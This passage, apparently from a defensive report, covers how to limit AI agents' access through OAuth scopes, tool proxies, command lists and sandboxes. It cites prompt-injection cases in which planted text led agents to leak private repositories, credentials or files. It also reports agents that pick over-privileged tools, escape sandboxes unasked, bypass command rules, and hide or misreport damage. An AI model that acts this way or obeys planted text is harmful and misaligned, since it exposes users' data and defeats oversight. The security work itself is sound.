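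Broad tokens can do harm on GitHub, where programmers keep code in project folders called repositories. A classic GitHub token with the "repo" scope covers every repository its owner can open. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that such a token gives an agent about 40 tools through GitHub's MCP server, 16 of which can write. Summarising one project's open issues takes two read-only tools and access to one repository. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

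GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and a token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented the attack. But the same user may next ask the agent to repair a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and then to work on a different repository. A user who has to create a new token for each task will be tempted to go back to the broad one.

### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

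Several OAuth features make a token less useful to an attacker. They protect better against someone using a stolen token than against an agent misusing a token it legitimately holds.

One way to limit a connector is to tie each token to a single service. Model Context Protocol requires the app to name the server it wants a token for, and requires servers to reject tokens issued for any other. A malicious weather server that receives a user's token therefore cannot use it to access the user's mail server. The protocol also forbids servers from passing the tokens they receive to other services. According to Model Context Protocol, however, the binding works only if the authorization server supports it. The binding also does not stop a hijacked agent from misusing valid tokens it holds for both mail and files.

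A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. GitHub, for example, can issue registered apps tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories. Refresh tokens undo part of this benefit, since an app that holds one can keep getting new access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that an agent may keep working long after the user's first request, and so depends more on refresh tokens and on asking for permissions in stages. Even an hour is long enough for a hijacked agent to do harm, since it can forward a mailbox's most sensitive messages in seconds.

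A November 2025 revision of MCP added staged permission requests, which Model Context Protocol (2025) lists as "incremental scope consent". In the boiler example, the agent could start with a token that only lets it read the calendar. When it tries to create the entry, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the app opens a second consent screen. The user then decides whether to allow writing when the task requires it, which is easier than judging a long list of permissions in advance. But a planted instruction can trigger the same screen, and many users would approve it out of habit.

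Another weakness of the staged approach is that the agent's access grows with each new kind of task. Under the Model Context Protocol, an app that requests a new scope is supposed to request all its earlier scopes again too. Otherwise, a token for writing events might no longer be able to read them. Least privilege also limits how long access lasts, but this procedure sets no time limit and has no step for giving scopes back. After a year, a user who approved each scope for a good reason may have an agent with nearly full access.

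In 2023, the OAuth standards body published an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets an app describe in detail the access it's requesting, instead of sending a scope name. A bank could then ask the user to approve one payment of a stated amount to a named shop. An email service could in principle let an agent read a single thread for one hour. But the service has to build support for such requests, and the extension isn't among the standards that MCP's current authorization rules are based on.

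### A separate identity for the agent

An agent usually acts through tokens that represent the user. A service may record which app made a request, but it decides whether to allow the request based on the user's rights. The alternative is to give the agent its own account, as an employer might for a temporary assistant. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that every agent should have a dedicated identity with a specific scope.

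A home user can partly limit an agent's access without special software by creating a second calendar account for the agent and sharing one calendar with it. The agent then sees only what the user shares. Its changes appear under its own name, which makes it easier to work out afterwards what it did, and the user can close its account without losing access to their own. Mail is harder to divide this way because most of what people want help with arrives in their main inbox. They can forward selected messages to the agent's address, but a forwarded message can still contain an attacker's instructions. The separate account limits what the agent can reach if it follows them.

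Large organisations can manage connector access centrally. Descope, which sells login software, describes an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, in which a company's identity system controls which apps may reach which servers for which employees. Employees see no consent screens, which removes decisions that people make badly, but an overly permissive policy will then apply to the whole workforce.

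### How well remote servers follow the rules

All of this depends on the server checking tokens properly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how servers handle authentication in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They contacted 28,715 candidates found through two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth.

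The 40.55% figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one exposed a company's customer database, which was meant for internal use but had no authentication. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

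The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was that they let any app register automatically and accepted whatever return address it gave. An attacker could register an app with their own address and send the victim a link to the service's real sign-in page. If the victim approved, the one-time code would go to the attacker. The secret from step 4 does not prevent this, because the attacker began the exchange and so generated the secret. On 72 servers, the victim might not see where the code was going.

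The result for the 119 servers may not hold for all OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that allowed automatic registration, the feature with the most common flaw, and they had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls. Well-protected servers were therefore less likely to be in the sample. The flaws ranged from a missing detail on a consent page to a complete account takeover, and nine received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Even so, some of the tested servers gave access to real project data and error logs, and their users had no practical way to tell that anything was wrong.

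The current edition of MCP keeps automatic registration only for compatibility with older systems. The preferred method is for an app to publish its identity and permitted return addresses at a web address it controls, where the authorization server can check them. This should make the most common flaw rarer as servers adopt the method.

### Finding the smallest sufficient set of scopes

Even if the server is sound, someone has to choose the scopes, which is harder than it looks from their names. Google Calendar has 17 scopes for 37 operations, and 24 of those operations are each permitted by more than one scope. In *MiniScope* (2025), Zhu, Tseng and colleagues at Berkeley and IBM describe a program they built to choose scopes automatically.

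MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes into one or more trees, with the broadest scopes at the top. It lists the operations each scope permits, using the service's public documentation, and places one scope below another if the second permits every operation the first does. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of operations. MiniScope then weights each scope by the number of operations it permits and looks for the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total weight.

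A small invented calendar service shows why this takes some calculation:

| Scope | Operations it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Details | read time zone, read calendar name | 2 |
| Events | list events, open event, read time zone | 3 |
| Full | all ten operations, including adding and deleting events | 10 |

Suppose the plan is to read the time zone and list the events. A simple method would take the narrowest scope for each operation, which gives Details for the first and Events for the second, at a total cost of 5. MiniScope considers the plan as a whole. Let D, E and F each be 1 if the agent gets the scope with that initial and 0 if it doesn't. The program must then

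minimise 2D + 3E + 10F, subject to D + E + F ≥ 1 and E + F ≥ 1.

The first condition ensures that some scope permits reading the time zone, and the second does the same for listing events. The best solution is E = 1 with the others at 0, which gives the agent only the Events scope and has an objective value of 3. This is an integer linear program, and standard software solves one this small almost instantly.

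If the user then asks to add a calendar entry, the task requires the Full scope, which also allows deleting everything. MiniScope can select only from the scopes the service offers.

MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent needs but doesn't already have, either once, for the session or permanently. Session permissions expire when the conversation ends, a time limit that MCP's staged requests lack. MiniScope holds the real account tokens and gives the agent a substitute that works only through MiniScope, so a hijacked agent cannot take a token and use it elsewhere.

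#### What it costs and what it found

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. In the most complex tasks, it increased the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds. Having a language model choose the scopes took 20.5 seconds and cost about six cents per request. Even the best models found the smallest set of scopes only 70% to 83% of the time, and they usually erred by allowing too much. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope interrupted the user on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was, and real people would find the upper rate tiresome.

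The same paper also compared the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with those their listed functions needed, and found that six connectors requested too much access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which advertised read-only functions, requested scopes covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting email. Claude's Gmail and Google Calendar connectors requested only what they needed, but its Google Drive connector had an optional scope that allowed more than reading. These results date from December 2025, and both companies may have changed their connectors since.

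Counting operations is a crude way to measure danger, because it gives reading a calendar's name the same weight as deleting the calendar. It also ignores how much data a scope exposes. Google's scope for reading public events permits more kinds of operation than its scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks the public scope as broader and could give an agent access to private events when it only needed public ones. Zhu and colleagues say that developers can substitute a different measure.

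A more serious limitation is that MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which the agent may have made after reading an attacker's text. In the paper's example, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it, and the agent asks for permission to send and delete. MiniScope ensures that this request appears, but the user still has to notice that a reply doesn't require deletion and refuse the request.

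### Taking tools away from the model

An app can avoid that decision by fixing the list of available tools in advance and enforcing it outside the model. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers, can do this. When the agent requests the list of tools, the proxy returns only the permitted ones, and it refuses calls to any others. Enclawed's closed list of tools works on the same principle.

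The easier alternative is to tell the model which tools it may use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared the two approaches on 200 tasks designed to tempt the model into using a forbidden tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override its access controls and pay a refund. Uppala showed each model between 71 and 182 tools, some of them forbidden. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden one.

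| Model | No restriction | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written list named every permitted tool and forbade all others, but no model obeyed it completely. On a test machine, the proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request for the list of tools.

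The percentages for the written list are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't decline or ask a question. In a second test, the models didn't have to call a tool, and they received 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With only the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99 of them. These were different requests, but the result suggests that much of its 11.5% came from having to call a tool. The three models are also small, and larger ones may follow such a list more faithfully. A written list is still not equivalent to a proxy, because the model can ignore the list.

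#### What the zero means

The zero in the last column results from the design and would be the same for any model. The model never saw the forbidden tools, and the proxy would have rejected a call to one. This design guarantees that no call to a forbidden tool gets through the proxy, as long as the proxy works correctly, the permission list is right and nobody has forged the agent's credentials.

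Like Enclawed's list, the guarantee doesn't cover misuse of a permitted tool. If an agent is allowed to search and send mail, the proxy will pass calls that leak the user's bank statements. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that can bypass the proxy, for instance by running a command that contacts the service directly with a token stored on the same computer. Uppala also excludes malicious tool descriptions and agents that hand work to other agents with broader permissions.

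A model may still make a call after the tool it needs has been removed. With the proxy in place, Llama made a call on 71 of the 100 requests that permitted tools couldn't satisfy, presumably with a tool that didn't fit the request. On ordinary tasks, Llama succeeded more often with the proxy than with the written list (82.1% versus 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% versus 60.7%). The proxy never refused a permitted call, so the differences came from how the models chose among fewer tools.

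Proxies are most useful where scopes are too coarse, because they can examine the details of a call as well as the name of the tool. A proxy that holds a Gmail token for drafting and sending could offer the agent only a tool for saving drafts. Another could allow messages only to the landlord's address. Slack's usual permission covers everyone in a workspace, and Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest a stricter check that could limit the agent to one channel. But the proxy holds the broad token, so a flaw in the proxy would expose everything the token covers.

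### Choosing among permitted tools

Even with scopes and proxies in place, an agent often has more than one tool for a task. It might answer a question about tomorrow's meetings with a tool that reads the calendar or with one that searches the user's mail, files and calendar together. The second tool exposes far more data if something goes wrong.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models make this choice. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

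Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models chose powerful tools much more often after other tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two. Every scenario included these failures, so the percentages are too high for ordinary use, but a real agent will encounter similar errors when a service malfunctions.

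The finding matters for security because the agent does this with no attacker involved. If a user grants both a narrow and a broad tool, expecting the agent to keep the broad one for emergencies, the agent may use the broad one after only a brief network fault. The safest remedy is to leave out the broad tool if the narrow one is enough.

#### Making authority cost something

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite these results to support a scheme they call elastic least privilege. The agent normally holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more for a short period, called a lease, within limits its owner sets. The permissions it holds use up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return permissions early. If the budget runs out, it loses everything above the baseline.

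The price per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and how close the agent is to a forbidden combination:

price = s × (sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions), where s = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. An organisation's security team can forbid an agent from combining three things in one session: exposure to text from strangers, access to private data, and a way to send data out or change things. The fraction of that combination the agent already has is φ, so s is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third.

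In the researchers' example, an agent that has read public comments wants to repair a program in a public repository. It is charged 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute for permission to read the code. Write permission adds a second element of the forbidden combination, which raises the charge for both permissions to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, adds write permission for the next six and then returns both, the total charge is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would bring the total to 240 units.

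The proposal is untested, and these numbers come from a simulation with parameters chosen to show how the scheme behaves. The scheme also relies on every route to the user's accounts going through the system that issues the permissions, which is hard to ensure on a home computer with old tokens in various settings files. The budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, but a single leaked file may be all an attacker wants. The proposal would therefore forbid irreversible actions outright or require the owner to approve each one.

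Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this idea in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10, but did not enforce any restrictions. The notes reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or about half. Notes in the same format about response times had no such effect, so the models were responding to the information about privilege.

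On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. They worked better with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the tasks still failed or used a powerful tool, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The notes take little effort to add and are apparently worth having, but they have to come from someone the user trusts, because a dishonest server could describe its most dangerous tool as harmless.

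## Confining local commands and files

Commands that an agent runs on the user's computer have no scopes to narrow and normally run with all the user's rights. An app can inspect the text of a command before running it, or have the operating system restrict which files and network addresses the command can reach. Many desktop agents do some of both, but an agent can get around a text check much more easily than the operating system's restrictions.

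### Why command lists fail

A command list is a set of patterns that the app compares with each command. A match can let the command run, block it or bring up an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted 120 default rules in Codex and 122 in Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, where the rules take up 5,600 lines of code.

A list of forbidden commands fails whenever its author overlooks something. To prevent deletion, the author might forbid "rm", the usual delete command on macOS and Linux. But the agent can also delete files with "unlink", an option of the "find" command or a line of Python. An agent may get around the list even when no attacker is involved, because agents often look for another way to finish a task when their first attempt fails.

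A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks any command its author forgot. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Omitting a harmless command from the permitted list interrupts the user, which is less serious than the loss of files that can follow when a forbidden list omits a harmful command.

Even so, a permitted list is only as strict as the most powerful program on it. Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. If a rule permits every command that starts with "python", the app checks only for that word, so the agent can write a script that erases a folder, reads saved passwords or starts a program that the list doesn't permit. Less obvious programs have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues cite cases in which attackers wrote files or ran their own code by adding options to permitted commands.

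According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow-rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had in effect allowed every command; in the second, about half of them had, or roughly 24% of active users.

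The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to promote auto mode, so it had a reason to make hand-written rules look bad, but settings files are fairly direct evidence of what people do. Someone who runs Python programs all day has an obvious reason to stop the app from asking about each one. Auto mode ignores rules this broad and sends the commands to the automated reviewer, but the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

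### How a sandbox works

A sandbox avoids the problem of interpreting commands. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection while the program runs, so the command's wording makes no difference. Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic documents it, works like this:

1. Claude Code starts the command inside the boundary. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system, and on Linux it uses a tool called bubblewrap.
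2. Every program that the command starts, known as a child process, inherits the same limits. A Python script therefore cannot escape by launching something else.
3. The command can change files in the project folder and a temporary folder. The user can add other folders.
4. The command can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.
5. The command has no direct route to the internet. It has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the name of each server with a list of permitted ones. The list starts out empty, and normally the app asks the user when a command first needs a new address.

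Some files inside the project folder need extra protection because other programs will later act on them. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, can run small programs called hooks when the user saves or merges work. If a sandboxed command could plant a hook, it might later run with the user's full rights, so Claude Code blocks changes to hooks and to its own settings files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar protection in Codex, and the code editor Zed doesn't even let its agent ask for permission to write in Git's folder. Docker, which makes container software, warns that hooks don't appear in Git's usual list of changes, so a user reviewing that list would miss them.

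#### Keeping credentials outside

Commands often need a password or token to do legitimate work, such as downloading code from a private repository. A credential broker lets them do this work without giving them the credential. The broker runs outside the sandbox, holds the credential and adds it to requests that it approves.

Claude Code can optionally give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of a real token. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the token when a request goes to a server the user has chosen, so a malicious script that copies the placeholder gets a useless string. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this, and Anthropic still labels that feature experimental. On Macs, the app blocks access to a protected credential file instead of substituting a placeholder.

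A broker can also check what the request would do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the web version of Claude Code, where the agent works on Anthropic's servers. The broker confirms that the agent is sending code only to the branch the user configured, then attaches the user's GitHub token. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI removes secrets after a setup phase, before the agent starts work.

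Like short-lived tokens for connectors, these arrangements prevent theft better than misuse. If the broker permits uploads to a repository, a hijacked agent can still upload bad code there.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Developers can also put the agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. A container gives a group of programs their own file system. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system. They differ mainly in what they share with the user's real computer:

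| Method | What it isolates | What it normally shares | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | A command and its child processes | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Some tools fail inside it |
| Container | A group of programs with their own files | The kernel, and any folders the user adds | Setting up and starting the container |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | Any folders the user adds | Starting up a second system |

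Sandboxes and ordinary containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network. A serious flaw in the kernel could let code break out of them. Code in a virtual machine would usually also have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine. Some containers add protection between their programs and the kernel. Anthropic uses one of these, gVisor, for the code that Claude's web chat runs on Anthropic's servers.

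Anthropic chose among these methods partly by how well users could supervise the agent. It expected Claude Code's users, mostly programmers, to understand a request to leave the sandbox. Claude Cowork's users often can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic put Cowork's commands in a virtual machine. But companies' security software can't monitor what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, though it acknowledges that these don't provide live monitoring.

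Strong isolation does little to protect files that the agent can still reach from inside it. A virtual machine with access to the user's entire home folder protects that folder less than a simple sandbox that can reach only one project.

Confining Codex on Windows has required more improvisation. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI first combined several Windows permission features to limit where Codex could write files. OpenAI later had Codex create separate Windows accounts to run the agent's commands, with firewall rules that control their network access. This applies the idea of a separate agent identity to the local computer.

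### What Claude, Codex and Cursor do by default

The protection most people get depends on the default settings. The table compares Anthropic's two agents with Codex and with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It covers commands that run inside each product's boundary. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the editor's settings.

| Product | Is the boundary on by default? | Files a command can change | Files it can read | Network |
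|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders | Almost the whole disk | Addresses the user approves |
| Claude Cowork | Yes, a virtual machine | Folders the user connects | Folders the user connects | Filtered by a list |
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | Users can block chosen files | Off |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that work inside it | Project and temporary folders | Most of the disk | Nearly 100 preset addresses |

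Claude Code's defaults are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice. In May 2026, Anthropic described auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one." Three months later it turned auto mode on by default, but users still have to turn on the sandbox themselves. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux, so it doesn't confine commands that run directly on Windows.

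Codex starts with the strictest network setting, but a user who turns on network access gets unrestricted access unless they also enable a separate filter. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff. It says it requires them to use the sandbox and asks for approval before the agent contacts unfamiliar addresses.

On 1 October 2026, Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project, but the more permissive setting remains the default. Cursor also has a preset list of addresses, mainly sources of programming tools, that the agent can reach without asking. The list spares users many prompts but includes sites where anyone can open an account.

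### A script, a key file and an unknown server

Suppose a user downloads a project and asks the agent to set it up. The project contains a script that tries to read the user's SSH key, a file that can log in to other computers, and then to send the key to an unknown server. An approval prompt would show only a routine setup command. What happens next depends on the limits:

| Limits in force | Reading the key | Contacting the server | Result |
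|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | The attacker gets the key |
| Files only | Fails | Succeeds | The key is safe, but the script can send out the project's files |
| Network only | Succeeds | Fails | The script can't send the key yet, but can change files elsewhere on the computer |
| Files and network | Fails | Fails | The script can damage only the folders it may write to |

Network limits alone keep the key on the computer at first, but a script with full access to the disk could alter a file that runs whenever the user opens a new command window. That code would later run outside the sandbox, with a normal internet connection, and could send the key then. File limits alone fail because the agent needs access to the project to do its work, and the project may itself be confidential.

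With Claude Code's sandbox on and its other settings unchanged, the script could read the key. The proxy would stop it from connecting to the unknown server, and the app would ask the user whether to allow the address, so the key's safety would depend on one answer. In auto mode, the app would refuse the connection, and the agent could try again only by naming the server for the automated reviewer to judge. Blocking reads outside the project removes this risk because the script can't get the key.

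An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed how little the model's judgement can help in such a case. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked routine, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped it. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show that this attack was reliable but don't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

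### The effect on prompts

A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval prompts, because the app doesn't need to ask about commands that can do only limited harm. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Anthropic did not say how many users or tasks the 84% reduction in prompts was based on, and its employees may not work like other people. The figure also reflects convenience rather than security, since a sandbox with very loose rules would reduce prompts too. Still, people may well answer eight prompts more carefully than fifty, since Anthropic's paid testers did worse as prompts piled up.

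### 290 reports of mishandled files

To study what happens when these protections are missing or fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub's issue pages. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its labels.

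Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44% of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

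Most of the reported problems didn't involve an attacker. Zhong and colleagues found prompt injection in only 21 of the 290 reports, whereas in 130 the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. Attacks are probably more common than this suggests, because users are less likely to notice that someone has copied a file than that a file is missing.

Failures in the app's own protections contributed to 147 reports. In 77 of them, the app had restricted its built-in file tools but left the shell open. For example, an agent that could not open a file with the reading tool could display it with a shell command. Fifty-two involved command lists that were wrong about what a command would do. In 41, the sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside it.

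The study can't show how often agents damage files, because people post about sessions that go badly wrong and not about uneventful ones. It also can't rank the products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each. The reports also come from programming, where agents run far more commands than they would for someone managing a calendar.

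### Staging, snapshots and undo

Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could locate the damage, 42% involved damage outside the project folder. A sandbox could have prevented much of this. It would have helped less in the other 58%, because an agent usually needs write access to the project's files. The researchers therefore built YoloFS, a Linux file system that lets the agent work freely but makes its changes reversible.

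YoloFS stages each change by saving it separately and leaving the original file alone. The agent sees the folder as if the change had already happened. When the agent finishes, the user gets a list of the files it added, altered, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to apply the changes. The agent can't make that decision itself.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If a command that should only build a program also deletes a folder of photographs, the agent can notice the deletion, return to the previous snapshot and try something else. Snapshots take few resources because YoloFS keeps a running record of changes instead of copying the whole disk each time.

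Undo can't help once a secret has leaked, so by default YoloFS asks the user when a program tries to open something in the home folder. The prompt names the file, such as the SSH key from the earlier example, and appears however the program tries to open it. The user doesn't have to predict which files a task will need.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to fit the task, so the agents kept them, but the user could still have rejected them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and needed the user less often. These results are promising, although 11 tasks are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The approach also depends on someone reading the final list of changes.

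Most users will have to rely on more ordinary ways to undo an agent's changes. Programmers can use Git to restore earlier versions, and OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in folders without version control. But Git doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent may be able to delete Git's history. A backup that the agent cannot reach avoids this problem.

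Claude Cowork offers a simpler limit. A folder can be set to read-only, full access, or an option that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. Cowork must also get the user's permission before permanently deleting anything. Neither protection stops the agent from replacing a document's contents with something wrong, and in the 290-report study, bad writes were slightly more common than deletions.

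### Files that left through a permitted address

Claude Cowork's isolation first failed publicly in January 2026, two days after release. The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on a user who had connected a folder of confidential files and then added a document from elsewhere. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the document contained instructions in text too small and pale to see. These instructions led Claude to upload one of the user's files to the attacker's account.

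The virtual machine blocked most of the internet, but it had to permit Anthropic's address because Cowork can't work without it. Anyone with an Anthropic account can also store files at that address. The network filter let the file through because its destination was on the allowed list, and the user saw no approval prompt. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model at the time, but a variation also worked on the much stronger Opus 4.5. PromptArmor said that Anthropic had already acknowledged the same weakness in Claude's chat product but had not fixed it.

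Anthropic later closed this route. It said in May that a proxy inside the virtual machine now checks requests to Anthropic's address and passes only those with the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The check has to happen on the user's side because the two kinds of request look the same when they reach Anthropic's servers.

The company concluded from the case that permitting an address means permitting everything anyone can do there. The fix applies to Anthropic's address, but the same problem can arise at any site that accepts uploads from strangers. Cursor's preset list includes GitHub and every address under googleapis.com. Docker's defaults also include the Google entry, though Docker warns that it covers many unrelated services and advises users to remove the entries they don't need.

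Filters can also miss traffic. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the server name that a program supplies and doesn't look inside encrypted connections, so Anthropic warns that a program might disguise its real destination. In Cowork, the network filter doesn't apply to web searches. Pluto Security, which examined the product, says Anthropic documents this exception but it's easy to miss, and recommends that administrators turn web search off unless people need it. A search sends words chosen by the agent to an outside service, so it can carry a little private information.

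### Work that needs a way out

Some legitimate tasks fail inside a sandbox. Docker doesn't run in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect through its proxy even when the user has permitted the server. On a Mac, the sandbox also prevents commands from opening other applications. Every product that sandboxes commands therefore needs a way to handle such tasks, and a hijacked agent might use any exception to the sandbox.

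Claude Code lets the user name commands that always run outside the sandbox. These exceptions can be broader than they look. If the user exempts a script in the project folder, for example, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full rights. If a command only needs access to another folder or network address, Anthropic recommends allowing that access and keeping the command in the sandbox.

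When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, normally after the user or the automated reviewer approves. But an existing allow-rule for the command also approves the retry, so a user who once allowed every command starting with "python" has let the agent run any Python script outside the sandbox without a prompt, at least when auto mode is off. Many users have written such rules for interpreters, and these rules can cancel the protection of a sandbox they turn on later.

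Users can disable these second attempts with a "strict" setting. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Users should turn on a separate setting that makes the app refuse to start instead.

Zed's approach is more cautious. Its agent can ask for extra access for a limited time, and the prompt lists the access requested and the reason. Users can judge this more easily than a request to switch the sandbox off, but an agent following planted instructions can give a convincing reason. Anthropic also reports that its own models have occasionally escaped a sandbox without asking, to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

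Exceptions to confinement can also become part of a product's design. Cowork originally ran entirely inside its virtual machine, so nothing outside could exempt the agent from its limits. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program onto the user's computer and kept the virtual machine only for code the agent runs. According to Anthropic, Cowork now reads and writes connected folders from outside the virtual machine, and its own permission checks restrict it to those folders.

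Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because commands and scripts remain confined. That is reasonable for code the agent writes, but the user's files now depend on Anthropic's own checks as well as on the hypervisor. In the same account, Anthropic says its failures came from components it built itself, not from the standard ones.

Local MCP servers also moved out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some need to reach databases and other programs on the computer. They now run with the user's ordinary rights, as desktop extensions do. If a user adds a local server that can run commands, as in the calendar case, the virtual machine doesn't confine those commands.

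Claude Code's sandbox has the same gap, since it covers shell commands but not local servers or the agent's built-in file tools. To put all of these inside one boundary, the company advises running all of Claude Code in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox software. The user must then decide which folders and addresses the entire agent needs, and a hijacked agent can still use anything inside that boundary.

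## Keeping untrusted content away from powerful tools

A narrow token or a sandbox limits one tool at a time, but the calendar-entry attack on Claude used two tools that were each acceptable alone. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a similar attack in which a hostile web page leads an agent to delete the user's files through a shell. Gaire and colleagues call this cross-primitive escalation because read-only access ends up triggering a change.

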